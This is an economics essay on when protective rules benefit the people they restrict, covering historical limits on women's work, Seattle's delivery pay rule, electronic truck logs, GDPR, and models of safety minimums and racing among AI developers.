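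Surveys from 1967 and 1971 also fit the theory. Men in low-skilled jobs were less likely than other men to approve of a mother taking a full-time job, but the difference largely disappeared among men whose own wives worked. Married women's answers followed a similar pattern. However, the question was about working mothers, not legal limits, and people can disapprove of mothers working without wanting a law against it.

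Goldin offers a competing account, in which workers wanted shorter hours for everyone. Doepke and colleagues found that strikes and union strength did not predict which states adopted the laws. They also point out that the laws left out farm workers and household servants, although service was the largest occupation for women at the start of the century. This omission makes much more sense if the aim was to limit competition for men's jobs than if it was to protect women's health. But the unskilled men whom Doepke and colleagues count as supporters were probably also the men most eager to shorten their own hours. A state with many such voters might have limited women's hours to reduce competition for men's jobs, to shorten hours for everyone, or both.

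Doepke and colleagues also assume in their model that the laws gave women no benefit. They argue that if the benefits had been large enough, employers and women could have agreed on shorter hours without a law. But such agreements can fail, as they would for Mill's workers or in the rat race described earlier, so women could have gained from a law even if self-interested men cast most of the votes for it.

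### Minimum wages and night work

States also set minimum wages for women, which gave employers a more direct reason to hire men. *The Economics of Gender-Specific Minimum Wage Legislation* (Marchingiglio and Poyker, 2024) studies the laws that eleven states and the District of Columbia introduced from 1912. Records from Oregon show the law raised the pay of women who had earned less than the minimum. The weekly wage a quarter of the way up the pay scale rose from $6 to between $8 and $8.49, while better-paid women earned the same as before.

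Across all counties, the two researchers found no clear change in women's employment. They then compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of state borders, which probably had similar economies. In the industries covered by a minimum wage, women's employment fell by about 3.1 percent, while men's rose by 1.2 percent. The ratio of women to men employed fell most, by 7.5 percent, in industries where neither sex made up more than three-quarters of the workforce. Married women were especially likely to stop working.

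If pay elsewhere rose as it did in Oregon, many more women gained from these laws than lost their jobs, though men did replace some women. But in counties where a single industry dominated, higher pay went with more jobs for women. One likely reason is that women there had few other employers to choose from, so firms had been able to pay them less than their work was worth.

Haddad and Kattan (2024), in *Female-Specific Labor Regulation and Employment*, found that bans on night work for women helped bring American women into the workforce, even though employers had to give every night shift to a man. They compared states that adopted rules on night work, health and safety, and seating at different times. Night-work bans and health and safety rules raised the likelihood that a woman had a job by about 4 to 8 percent, with the largest gains among younger women and married women without children.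 Haddad and Kattan suggest that the laws made jobs more pleasant or made it seem more respectable for a woman to work.

The total can rise even when many women who already worked at night lose their jobs or shifts. After the Triangle Shirtwaist factory fire of 1911, New York barred women from night work in factories. Gotham Center's *Working Against Type* explains that the law counted the presses of morning newspapers as factories. Women printers and proofreaders lost their night shifts, which were the shortest and best paid in the trade, while men could still work them. Two of the printers asked their union to help them get their jobs at *The New York Times* back. According to Daily Suffragist's *No Night Work for Women* (2019), the union refused, and three women began their own campaign for an exemption.

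When the state later extended the ban to public transport, thousands more women lost their jobs. *We Were Put Out of Good Jobs* (Tiven, 2025) describes how women who had lost night work formed the Women's Equal Opportunity League, which opposed all labour laws that applied to only one sex. The league eventually won repeal of the night-work ban for printers, elevator operators and transit workers. The ban had shut these women out of good jobs they wanted to keep, even if it encouraged other women to look for daytime work.

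Evidence from Taiwan also suggests that limits on women alone can reduce their employment. *The Impact of Protective Measures for Female Workers* (Zveglich and Rodgers, 2003) compared industries and groups of workers that the law covered with those it did not. Limits on women's hours reduced both the hours they worked and the number employed. Maternity benefits increased both, perhaps because they let women return to jobs they would otherwise have had to leave. A protection for women alone need not shut them out if it makes them more willing to stay in work and does not stop them from doing the job.

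Between 2014 and 2017, seven Indian states relaxed a ban on women working in factories at night. The Factories Act of 1948 had let women work there only between 6 a.m. and 7 p.m. *From Dusk Till Dawn* (Gupta, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) found that factories with at least 250 workers employed 13 percent more women after the change, while the number of men did not change significantly. The ban had therefore kept women out of factory jobs without clearly protecting men's jobs.

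Results differed in services. Kaur, Arora and Singh, in *Cinderella No More*, studied states that lifted similar bans in service businesses after 2017. Women became 10.1 percent more likely to work in services and 5.3 percent less likely to work elsewhere, but their overall employment did not change. Even so, the women who moved could choose jobs that the ban had closed to them.

### When a limit on some became a limit for all

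American men's hours fell during the First World War without a general law. In 1917 the Supreme Court upheld an Oregon law that required overtime pay for men. The federal Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 set a minimum wage for men and women in the industries it covered and required time and a half after 40 hours a week, so an employer could no longer avoid these costs by hiring a man instead of a woman. The overtime rule also let people work longer if their employer was willing to pay the higher rate, so it was less likely than a ban to take away work they wanted.

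The states did not, however, extend women's night-work bans and lifting limits to men, most of whom had no wish to give up night shifts or heavier jobs. Courts instead used the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which prohibited sex discrimination at work, to remove the restrictions on women. In one case, a Georgia telephone company refused to promote Lorena Weeks because state law barred women from lifting more than 30 pounds. Her lawyers pointed out that many women routinely carried children of that weight, and she won on appeal in 1969.

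Bailey, Helgerman and Stuart (2022) found that women's wages grew by 4 to 12 percent more where the Civil Rights Act and the Equal Pay Act of 1963 had the greatest effect. The two Acts also banned unequal pay and other discrimination, so this difference does not measure what the old hours limits had cost women.

In 1990 the International Labour Organization, whose 1919 convention had barred women from night work in industry, adopted conditions for safe night work that applied to both sexes. Several of the Indian states that lifted their bans on women's night work also required employers to provide transport, prevent sexual harassment and leave at least twelve hours between shifts. Some of these conditions still make women more expensive to employ than men, which may be why large factories responded most when the bans were lifted. A minimum rest between shifts avoids that problem if it applies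 to everyone, because an employer cannot escape it by hiring a man.

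## What do recent labour and technology rules show about who gains?

A rule that binds everyone in a trade gives employers no reason to replace one group of workers with another, but it can still fail the people it restricts in other ways. Researchers can study recent rules more closely than the Factory Acts because they can follow individual workers, deliveries and apps before and after a rule took effect. They have found that some people gained, but some drivers earned no more despite higher pay for each job, some truckers obeyed one limit and broke another, and some small firms gave up.

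### People who gain when everyone stops

Japan and South Korea both shortened the standard working week by law. Long hours remained legal, but employers had to pay a higher overtime rate after fewer hours. If the threshold falls from 44 hours to 40, for instance, an employer must pay the higher rate for the last four hours of a 44-hour week, and so has a reason to send the worker home earlier.

In both countries, life satisfaction rose among the workers whom the change was most likely to affect, compared with other workers. Surveys that sample different people each time could mislead if the kind of person in those jobs had changed, but Korean data that followed the same people gave the same result. Korean wives also seem to have been happier when their husbands worked less, though the evidence is weaker.

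These workers gained much as Mill's would have, but perhaps for other reasons. They may have liked the higher overtime pay, or their employers may have been demanding longer hours than they wanted, even if workers were not competing with each other. Surveys of employed people also miss anyone who lost a job. To find out whether workers were caught in a collective-action problem, a researcher would have to ask each of them both what it would take for them to be the only one to stop working long hours and what it would be worth to them if everyone stopped.

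Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) asked those questions about social media in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. With real money at stake, more than 1,000 American college students put a value on giving up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks under three conditions.

| Condition | Average TikTok user | Average Instagram user |
|---|---|---|
| **The student leaves and everyone else stays** | Needs $55 | Needs $47 |
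| **The student leaves after the other participants at the university have had an offer of money to leave** | Needs $39 | Needs $37 |
| **All participants at the university leave, including the student** | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

In both the first and third rows, the student gives up TikTok for four weeks. This leaves the student $55 worse off in the first row and $24 better off in the third, and the only difference is what the others do. Someone who saw only the first row would conclude that TikTok made its users better off.

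The two figures also show how much it hurts to be the one who leaves. Write *u*(1, *X*) for what a student gets from using the app when a share *X* of the others use it, and *u*(0, *X*) for what the student gets without it. Set the value of a campus where nobody uses it, *u*(0, 0), at zero. Then

*u*(1, *X*) − *u*(0, *X*) = 55 and *u*(1, *X*) = −24,

so *u*(0, *X*) = −79. The average TikTok user is $24 worse off than on a campus without TikTok, but would be $79 worse off as the only person without it. For Instagram the figures are $6 and $53. Mill's workers were in the same position, because any of them who went home early alone would have been worse off still.

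The middle row helps to show whether students could quit the apps by agreeing to leave together. About 70 percent of users still wanted payment to leave when the others were offered money to leave too. If they had used the apps only because their friends did, they should have needed little or no money. Many would therefore be tempted to break a promise to quit together. The test is imperfect, because students could expect some of the others to refuse the money and stay.

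Bursztyn and colleagues gave the students a reason to answer honestly. After a student named a price for leaving, the researchers would draw an offer at random and make it only if it met that price. A student who would leave for $50 but asked for $70 could miss an offer of $60, and one who asked for $30 could have to leave for less than $50. The researchers also said they would carry out the campus-wide shutdown if they could recruit two-thirds of the students at a university. Participants in the Instagram survey thought, on average, that this had about a 45 percent chance of happening. Those who thought it more likely put an even lower value on the platform's existence, so doubts about the plan probably do not explain the result.

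Students might also pay to shut an app down simply because they dislike technology companies or other people's phone habits. The researchers checked this by repeating the experiment with map apps, which people miss out less by not using. Students wanted a substantial payment to accept a shutdown of maps for everyone.

Users disagree more than the averages suggest. Sixty percent of TikTok users would pay for everyone to leave, but only 46 percent of Instagram users would, so a shutdown of Instagram might well lose a vote among its users. Non-users were more willing to pay, at 83 percent of those without TikTok and 56 percent of those without Instagram (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026, *Product market traps in social media*). A campus-wide limit would help the average user of either platform but would fail the stricter test that every restricted person must gain.

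The TikTok result also depends on the question asked. Only 33 percent of its users said they would prefer a world without it, far fewer than would pay for a four-week shutdown. Some may have wanted a month's break from TikTok but not to lose it for good. Only about half of those who began the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study, so its participants may have been unusually dissatisfied. The experiment is strong evidence that people can use something every day and still want a rule against it, but it doesn't reliably show how many people in the wider population feel that way.

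### Higher pay for each delivery, but fewer deliveries

The students were choosing whether to restrict a fixed group, but in many trades, a rule that makes the work more attractive also brings in new people to share it. Delivery driving for apps such as DoorDash and Uber Eats is an example. Garin, Kovak and An (2026) explain that these drivers are independent contractors, paid per delivery, with no guaranteed hours or minimum wage.

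In January 2024, Seattle set a minimum base pay for app delivery drivers. The apps had to pay at least 44 cents a minute plus 74 cents a mile, or $5 if that was more, and tips did not count toward the minimum. A four-mile delivery that took twenty minutes would pay at least $11.76. The rule restricted drivers as well as apps, because drivers could not get more work by accepting less than the minimum.

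An, Garin and Kovak (2025), in *Delivering Higher Pay?*, used records from Gridwise, an app that drivers use to track their earnings across platforms and that covers about a tenth of platform drivers in Washington State. The researchers compared 377 frequent drivers who had worked in Seattle with 908 who had worked elsewhere in the state, from five months before the law to six months after it. The two groups' pay and workloads had moved in parallel before the law, so the later difference is a reasonable estimate of the law's effect.

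| Frequent Seattle drivers | Average before the law | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| **Base pay per delivery** | $4.88 | +$4.09 |
| **Tips per delivery** | $5.13 | −$1.51 |
| **Total pay per delivery, including adjustments** | $10.37 | +$3.56 |
| **Deliveries a month** | 106 | 26 percent fewer, among those still driving |
| **Delivery earnings a month** | $1,072 | No gain after the first month |

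These drivers made about half of their deliveries outside the city, where the law did not apply. On deliveries in Seattle, average base pay rose much more, from $5.37 to $12.52. But a driver who earns a third more per delivery and makes a quarter fewer deliveries has almost exactly the same income.

The drivers do not seem to have gained free time either. An and colleagues found no clear fall in the hours drivers spent on the apps, though the estimates were imprecise. On Uber Eats and Grubhub, the unpaid wait between deliveries rose by about five minutes, from an earlier average of six or seven. Drivers also travelled about a quarter of a mile further between a drop-off and the next pick-up, so they were using some of the wait to look for work at their own expense.

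Free entry can explain why the gain disappeared. A driver's average hourly earnings are

*E* = *pQ*/*N*,

where *p* is pay per delivery, *Q* is the number of deliveries customers order in an hour and *N* is the number of drivers. Suppose that 100 drivers share 200 deliveries an hour at $10 each, so each earns $20, which is also what they could earn in other work. A new rule raises pay to $12.50. If customers order as much as before, drivers now earn $25, and others join them until there are 125 drivers and each is back to $20. If higher prices cut orders to 160, the original 100 drivers are back to $20 without a single newcomer.

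In this model, drivers therefore gain only if something limits entry and the fall in orders does not cancel the rise in pay. An and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that a 1 percent rise in the price of ride-hailing trips in New York reduced demand by 0.68 percent. If customers in Seattle respond similarly, lower demand cannot explain all of the lost gain, and entry must have mattered too.

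The direct evidence that the law drew in new drivers is more mixed. Within three months of the law, newcomers made most of Seattle's deliveries, while in the rest of the state established drivers still made twice as many as newcomers. But newcomers' deliveries had grown at about the same rate in both places. Newcomers' share was larger in Seattle because they kept arriving as usual while the total amount of work shrank.

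The apps may also have caused some of the loss. Several added a fee of about $5 to Seattle orders, and Uber Eats and Instacart stopped customers from tipping at checkout. An and colleagues say the companies may have done this partly to turn drivers against the law. Without the fall in tips, monthly earnings would have risen. However, when Uber itself raised pay per trip in other markets, more drivers joined, waits grew longer and hourly earnings returned to their earlier level. Uber had no reason to undermine its own pay rise, so that result supports the explanation that new drivers entering the market held earnings down.

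Minimum pay rules work differently in ordinary employment. When Seattle raised its minimum wage for employees in 2015, existing workers lost some hours but still earned more overall, while fewer new workers found jobs. An employer that has to pay more can stop hiring, whereas a delivery app lets newcomers in and divides the work among more drivers. Existing employees therefore gained partly at the expense of people who could not get jobs. If the city limited the number of delivery drivers, they could gain in a similar way, but part of that gain would come from excluding others, and drivers would lose the freedom to start and stop work when they like.

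### Legal hours and faster driving

Seattle's apps complied with the pay rule, and most American truckers complied with limits on their driving hours when the government began to monitor them electronically. Drivers may spend no more than 11 hours at the wheel within a 14-hour window, under a law that FreightWaves dates to 1938. Since December 2017 they have had to record their hours on an electronic device in the cab, which made the existing limit harder to break. In principle, honest drivers stood to gain, because rivals could no longer win loads by driving illegal hours.

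The devices were meant mainly to improve safety. According to the University of Arkansas, the Department of Transportation predicted in 2015 that they would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year. In *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*, Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021) tested whether monitoring had worked as intended, using millions of driver inspections and all federally recordable crashes from January 2017 to September 2018.

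Drivers obeyed the hours limit more often. The researchers reported in EHS Today's *Has Technology Made Highways Any Safer?* (2019) that the most serious violations fell by about 36 percent soon after the rule began and by more than 50 percent once inspectors enforced it strictly. But crashes did not fall. According to the researchers' figures in Heavy Duty Trucking, accidents rose by 11.6 percent among drivers who owned and operated their own trucks and by 9 percent among carriers with two to twenty trucks. Inspectors also recorded more unsafe driving at carriers of every size, with the largest increases at small and medium-sized carriers that had not used the devices before.

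Scott and colleagues explain this by what criminologists call offence displacement, where people who can no longer get away with one offence commit another. Many truckers earn more when they drive more miles. A driver who used to cover 720 miles in twelve hours at 60 miles an hour has to average over 65 to cover them in eleven. In FreightWaves' *Research reveals mixed ELD safety effects*, Scott said that speeding tickets had increased for the smaller carriers, which is consistent with this explanation.

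The comparison by size makes the explanation more convincing, because bad weather or heavier traffic would have affected large carriers too, but drivers new to the devices changed their behaviour most. A surge in demand for trucking could still have affected small carriers differently. The data also end nine months after the rule began, before drivers and their customers had much time to agree on slower schedules. FreightWaves notes that the rate of fatal crashes involving large trucks rose by 5.4 percent between 2016 and 2020, but too much else changed in those years for this to be strong evidence against the devices.

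Small carriers probably lost from the change, at least at first. They lost illegal driving time they had been using, while large carriers that already monitored their drivers lost nothing and faced rivals who could no longer drive through the night. The small carriers had never had a right to that time, so losing it was not an ordinary compliance cost. But the drivers' response shows how competitors can react to a limit on one activity by competing harder in another. A limit on hours would protect drivers better if their pay did not depend on miles.

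### A data law that small firms found harder to meet

Some app developers may have found it easier to leave the market than to comply with the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. According to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, developers had to ask permission before using personal data for purposes such as targeted advertising. They also had to let people see, correct and erase their data.

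Some of this work costs about as much for a small app as for a large one. If that work costs $5,000 a year, an app with a thousand users pays $5 per user, while one with ten million pays 0.05 cents. The rule also limits how much both apps can earn from data, but only the fixed cost is likely to decide whether the small app survives.

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the GDPR caused about a third of available apps to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Using a model of the market, they estimated that app use and the benefit to users both fell by about a third in the long run. That estimate does not include the value of better privacy.

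Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that the study's estimate of departures was probably too high, because it had no comparison group of apps unaffected by the law. If Google had cleared neglected apps out of its store at about the same time, for example, those removals would have been counted as effects of the GDPR. The criticism casts more doubt on the size of the effect than on its direction. Some of the apps that left may also have had hardly any users, in which case their owners lost little.

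Departures alone do not show that the remaining apps gained. They may have picked up users from those that left, but they also had to comply with the rules and could earn less from data.

Studies of web technology vendors, which supply websites with services such as advertising and visitor statistics, give more direct evidence of who benefited. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, recorded which vendors more than 27,000 leading websites used. In the week after enforcement began, websites' use of vendors for EU residents fell by 15 percent. Websites were more likely to keep the largest vendors, and market concentration, which rises when big firms hold more of a market, increased by 17 percent.

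Johnson and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to vendors that use personal data and to the growing relative shares of companies owned by Google and Facebook. However, a larger share of a smaller market is not necessarily a gain. If a big vendor goes from 50 customers to 45 while its small rivals together go from 50 to 40, its share rises from 50 to 53 percent even though it has lost business. The changes had disappeared overall by the end of 2018 but lasted in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely, so large advertising vendors are the most likely to have gained from their rivals' difficulties.

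Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues found a similar rise in concentration when they followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months. Even websites that the GDPR did not cover, because their audiences were outside the EU, cut their connections to vendors. A small vendor could therefore lose customers that the law did not cover.

Lawmakers can spare small firms the fixed cost of complying by exempting them, as some AI bills do with size thresholds. But exempt firms also avoid the rule's restrictions, so they can take customers from the firms that must follow it.

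### Which features match the results?

| Case | Coverage | Entry | Compliance cost | Enforcement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Overtime in Japan and South Korea** | National | New employers faced the same penalty | Grew with the overtime used | Higher pay for each extra hour | Affected workers became more satisfied |
| **Campus shutdown of a social platform** | All participants at a university | Little chance to join during four weeks | Almost none beyond giving up the app | Proposed by the researchers, not yet tried | The average user would gain, but many would lose |
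| **Delivery pay in Seattle** | Deliveries in the city | Nearly free for drivers | Grew with the number of deliveries | Apps complied | Frequent drivers earned no more |
| **Electronic truck logs** | National | Fairly open to small carriers | A device, and the loss of illegal driving time | Strong on hours, weaker on speed | Hours violations fell, unsafe driving rose |
| **GDPR and apps** | Apps with users in the EU | Open, but more expensive | Partly the same for large and small | Regulators could impose large fines | Many apps left and fewer arrived |
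| **GDPR and web vendors** | Websites with visitors from the EU | Open, but websites preferred known vendors | Easier for large vendors to bear | Closest in advertising | Large vendors' share rose, lastingly in advertising |

Coverage was fairly broad in all of these cases, so it cannot explain why the results differed. Seattle's rule guaranteed newcomers the same minimum pay as established drivers, so newcomers could not undercut those drivers but could still take some of their deliveries.

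Ease of entry fits the results better. The two groups that gained, or would gain on average, were employees and students, and newcomers could not easily join either group and dilute the benefit. Where costs did not grow with a firm's size, small apps left and large vendors' position strengthened. In trucking, enforcement was effective but covered only one of the ways drivers competed, and the harm seems to have moved to another.

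Other explanations fit almost as well. The people who gained were also the only ones whose well-being the researchers measured directly, while the other studies counted earnings, crashes or firms. A study of Seattle drivers' satisfaction might have found that some valued higher pay per delivery even with longer waits, and a study of Japanese employers' profits might have found losses. The cases also come from very different markets, and they cover only a few of the sixteen combinations that would exist if each of the four features could only be high or low.

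These cases are therefore better for identifying what could go wrong with a new rule than for predicting how large its effects will be. A stronger test would introduce the same rule at different times in similar places, with limits on entry in only some of them, and follow everyone the rule restricts. An and colleagues did part of this in Seattle. When drivers stopped delivering, the researchers still counted them in the monthly averages, with delivery earnings of zero, so the result did not depend only on those who stayed.

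## Can a safety minimum leave every AI developer better off?

Unlike the studies of Seattle's drivers and Europe's apps, research on safety minimums for AI developers still relies mostly on mathematical models. These can show how a shared gain might arise, but not how large it would be. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) showed that a minimum can benefit every company it restricts, but that a badly placed one can make the product less safe. The companies in their model are supply-chain partners, not rivals: a developer trains a general-purpose model, and a specialist adapts it to a particular use, such as medical screening.

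### Partners who each invest too little

The regulator first announces a minimum safety level for the developer, the specialist or both. The two companies then agree how to share the revenue. Next, the developer builds the model and brings its safety to level *β*₀. Finally, the specialist raises the safety to *β*₁. If either company withdraws, both earn nothing.

The finished product brings in *rβ*₁, so buyers pay more for a safer one. If the developer receives a share *δ* of this revenue, the companies earn

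developer: *δrβ*₁ − *c*₀*β*₀²

specialist: (1 − *δ*)*rβ*₁ − *c*₁(*β*₁ − *β*₀)²

Here *c*₀ and *c*₁ measure how expensive safety is for each company. Costs rise with the square of the investment, so each improvement costs more than the last.

In the paper's worked example, *r*, *c*₀ and *c*₁ all equal 1 and the companies split the revenue equally. Each unit of safety brings in 1 of revenue, but the company that pays for it receives only half. The developer therefore stops investing at a safety level of 0.25, where the next unit would cost it 0.5. The specialist adds another 0.25 for the same reason. Final safety is 0.5, and each company receives 0.25, spends 0.0625 and earns 0.1875.

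Now suppose the law requires a safety level of 0.5 from the developer and 1 from the specialist. Each company has to add 0.5, which costs it 0.25, and receives 0.5 in revenue. Safety doubles, and each company's profit rises by a third, to 0.25.

The companies could not reach this outcome by promising each other to invest more in safety. The table shows how one company's earnings depend on how much safety each company adds.

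| | The partner adds 0.25 | The partner adds 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **This company adds 0.25** | 0.1875 | 0.3125 |
| **This company adds 0.5** | 0.125 | 0.25 |

Each company earns 0.0625 more by investing 0.25 than by investing 0.5, whatever its partner does, so the companies face the same dilemma as Mill's workers. The developer is in a worse position because it invests first. Once it has invested 0.5, the specialist can break its promise and earn 0.3125, leaving the developer with 0.125. A developer that foresees this will invest only 0.25.

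Laufer and colleagues call the law a "commitment device" for this reason. But two companies can sign a contract with penalties much more easily than thousands of mill workers could. A law improves most on a contract when a developer deals with many specialists, or when a court could not easily tell whether a company had done its share. In the second case, the regulator would also have trouble measuring safety.

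### Where in the supply chain should the minimum fall?

A minimum on the specialist alone can backfire. Suppose the law requires the specialist to bring the product's safety to 0.49 but sets no minimum for the developer. Without the rule, if the developer invested nothing, the product would reach only 0.25, because the specialist would add just its usual amount. With the rule, the specialist must supply the whole 0.49 itself, so the developer invests nothing and earns 0.245. The specialist receives the same revenue but spends 0.24, so it earns about 0.005. Final safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49.

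In the example, any minimum on the specialist between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect. Below 0.375, the product would bring in too little for the developer to gain by investing less, so the developer invests as before.

These figures are for an equal revenue split, but the companies might bargain differently once they knew the rule. Laufer and colleagues also calculated what happens if the companies choose the split that maximizes their combined earnings. The developer then takes 88 percent of the revenue and earns 0.37, the specialist earns nothing, and safety is again 0.49. If the companies instead chose a split that gave them equal earnings, each would earn about 0.125, so the rule would leave both worse off.

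The next table compares minimums at different points in the chain, again with an equal split.

| Minimum | Final safety | Developer earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| **0.49 for the specialist** | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| **1 for the specialist** | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| **0.5 for the developer** | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| **0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist** | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

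A strict minimum on the specialist raises safety, but the developer contributes only just enough to keep the specialist from withdrawing. A minimum on the developer alone helps the specialist at the developer's expense, and only the last rule helps both.

Laufer and colleagues proved two general results for companies with these revenue and cost formulas, as long as each receives some fixed share of the revenue. First, there is always some minimum that makes the product less safe when imposed on the specialist alone, even though it is below the level of safety the companies would reach without a rule. Second, both companies always gain if the law requires each of them to add slightly more than it otherwise would. If each must add an extra *ε*, the developer gains *δrε* − *c*₀*ε*² and the specialist gains (1 − *δ*)*rε* − *c*₁*ε*². Each company had already invested up to the point where its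 next unit just paid for itself, so a small extra investment of its own costs it almost nothing on balance, while its partner's extra investment brings it more revenue.

The researchers then let the companies invest in performance as well as safety, and solved 49,686 cases with different minimums and revenue shares. Both effects appeared again. The rules that helped both companies were those that burdened them about equally.

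Backfiring is less certain than the first theorem suggests. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) found no backfiring in a model where one provider sells access to several competing firms. An important difference is when the companies agree on the price. In Laufer and colleagues' model, they fix the revenue shares before the developer invests, so the developer keeps its share even if it invests less. In Tsoy's model, the provider invests first and bargains over its fee afterwards, and firms will pay more for an AI model that saves them safety work. A stricter minimum on the firms increases the work the provider can save them, so it invests at least as much as before. A regulator worried about backfiring could therefore check whether developers and their customers usually agree on prices before or after the safety work.

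Tsoy also found that the provider may invest too little, because the firms keep part of the benefit. A moderate minimum on the provider's investment can then increase the industry's total profit. But the provider had already chosen the investment that was best for itself, so it loses unless the firms compensate it. Moving existing liability for accidents from the firms to the provider changes only the fees, because the provider passes the cost on.

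### When developers race each other

A company gains from its partner's safety work because they sell the same product, but a rival's safety work may do nothing for it. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race between pairs of developers for a large prize. In each round, a developer either takes safety precautions or skips them. Precautions cost money and also take time, so a developer that skips them moves *s* times as fast. The first to finish wins the prize, and developers that finish together share it. But a developer that skips precautions loses everything with probability *p*.

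Suppose the prize is worth 100 per round of a careful race. If skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the race takes fewer rounds, so the prize is worth 150 per round. The table leaves out each round's costs and revenues, which are much smaller.

| Chance of losing everything | Both are careful | Both skip precautions | One skips them | Its careful rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
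| **50 percent** | 50 each | 37.5 each | 75 | 0 |
| **20 percent** | 50 each | 60 each | 120 | 0 |

At a risk of 50 percent, each developer skips precautions although both would earn more if neither did, so a safety minimum would help them both. At 20 percent, they earn more by skipping precautions, and the same minimum would reduce each one's payoff by 10. In general, the developers' individual and shared interests conflict when the risk *p* is between 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*), or between 33 and 78 percent in this example. Above that range, the model predicts that most developers will take precautions without a rule.

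Han and colleagues calculated which strategies would spread in a population of 100 developers that copy their more successful peers. When sanctions slowed every developer that skipped precautions, were effective and took little to impose, precautions spread even when the risk was low and developers would have earned more without them. The researchers call this over-regulation.

Their alternative is to let two developers sign a safety commitment before the race and to punish only those who sign and then break it. A developer that signs takes precautions only if its rival signs too, so a developer that refuses to sign cannot exploit a careful rival. When the risk is 50 percent, two signatories earn 50 each, but if either developer refuses, both earn 37.5. When the risk is 20 percent, two signatories still earn 50 each, but two developers that refuse earn 60 each, so refusing becomes more common.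 The regulator does not need to know the risk, because developers choose the better course themselves. The results were similar whether a rival or an outside institution imposed the punishment.

The model includes only developers' earnings, so a mandatory rule could still be justified at a risk of 20 percent if an accident would harm the public. The commitments are also only between pairs of developers. In a market with many developers, one refusal might lead all the others to drop their precautions, and Han and colleagues left commitments among larger groups to future work.

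### When one developer's accident harms them all

In Han and colleagues' model, a developer risks only its own earnings. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, instead assumes that a catastrophe caused by any frontier developer would destroy every frontier developer's business. Under this assumption, a developer that speeds up gets the full benefit of arriving earlier but bears only part of the risk it adds.

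In Gan's main scenario, three developers each put half of their computing power into making models more capable. They go from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe along the way. If they all followed the research limit that is best for them as a group, the same progress would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 6 percent. By Gan's formula, each developer's expected payoff would more than triple despite the wait. The scenario's inputs, including the 75 percent, are assumptions, so these figures illustrate the argument and are not forecasts.

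A voluntary promise would not hold here either. Gan measures the temptation to break it by how much one more month of delay must reduce the cumulative hazard before a developer will accept the delay. Under a common rule, a reduction of 0.25 percentage points is enough. A developer in the race requires 8.3 points: 0.25 from the ordinary loss from waiting, 0.5 from ignoring the harm to rivals, and 7.5 from the fear of losing the prize. If one developer slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the risk falls much less than under a common rule.

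The shared gain in this scenario comes from a limit on speed. A minimum on safety work achieves less because developers respond by speeding up, much as American truckers did when electronic logs were required. If every developer had to raise its safety work from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, each would also raise its capability research from 50 to 75 percent. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 54 percent. Each developer would still come out ahead in the model, but Gan leaves out the revenue developers would lose by taking computing power away from customers, so the true gain would be smaller and could disappear.

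Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, asked when two firms would hold back without any law. In their model, a disaster that would end both businesses becomes possible once the more advanced firm's capabilities outrun safety knowledge, which improves at a steady rate. Each firm can watch its rival and change speed at any time. The outcome depends on how the risk of racing compares with two thresholds,

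(1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*,

where *g* is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed, *α* is how fast a firm's profit grows with its own capabilities, and *β* is how fast it shrinks with its rival's. Below the lower threshold, both firms earn more by racing, and a speed limit would hurt them. Above the upper one, racing by both firms is no longer stable, and they can keep pace with safety without a law. Between the two, firms might either race or keep pace, and both would earn more by keeping pace. A law could help them most in this middle range, by moving them out of a race that neither can end alone.

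Secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm that can hide a new model until release can build a lead before its rival reacts. In the middle range, provided the risk cannot rise too far, restraint then lasts only if the delay before the rival reacts is short enough. Requiring firms to reveal their internal progress might therefore help both without directly limiting their speed.

### Newcomers and unequal firms

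New competitors make a race harder to stop. In Gan's scenario, developers put 11 percent of their computing power into capability research when there are two of them, 50 percent when there are three, and 95 percent, the most the model allows, when there are four. With more developers, they could gain more from a common limit, but it has to cover more companies.

A minimum can also raise an established provider's profit by keeping newcomers out, even though both must meet the same standard. In Tsoy's model, a newcomer that wins one customer must recover its whole safety bill from that customer, while the established provider spreads its bill over all of them. Suppose four firms buy access for a flat fee, and each has as much bargaining power as the provider. The provider can then charge each firm half of the newcomer's safety bill on top of running costs. That brings in twice the bill, and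 half of this is left as profit after the provider pays for its own safety work. If a stricter minimum raised everyone's bill from 10 to 20, the established provider's profit would rise by the same amount, as long as the firms still wanted to use AI.

Size also matters among the firms that buy access. A larger firm gains more from each improvement in safety because it has more sales. If accident costs fall in inverse proportion to the amount of safety data, a firm with four times the sales of another will choose twice as much safety. A common minimum between those two levels restricts only the smaller firm, which must pay for the additional data with a quarter of the larger firm's sales. If the smaller firm manages to pay, it has fewer accidents and becomes a stronger competitor, but if it gives up using AI, the larger firm gains.

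A common limit may leave the leader of a race worse off. Fudenberg and Koh found that when safety knowledge is far behind, the leading firm may prefer to keep racing despite the danger, because pausing would let its rival catch up. A rule that made the leader pause would then help the rival and hurt the leader.

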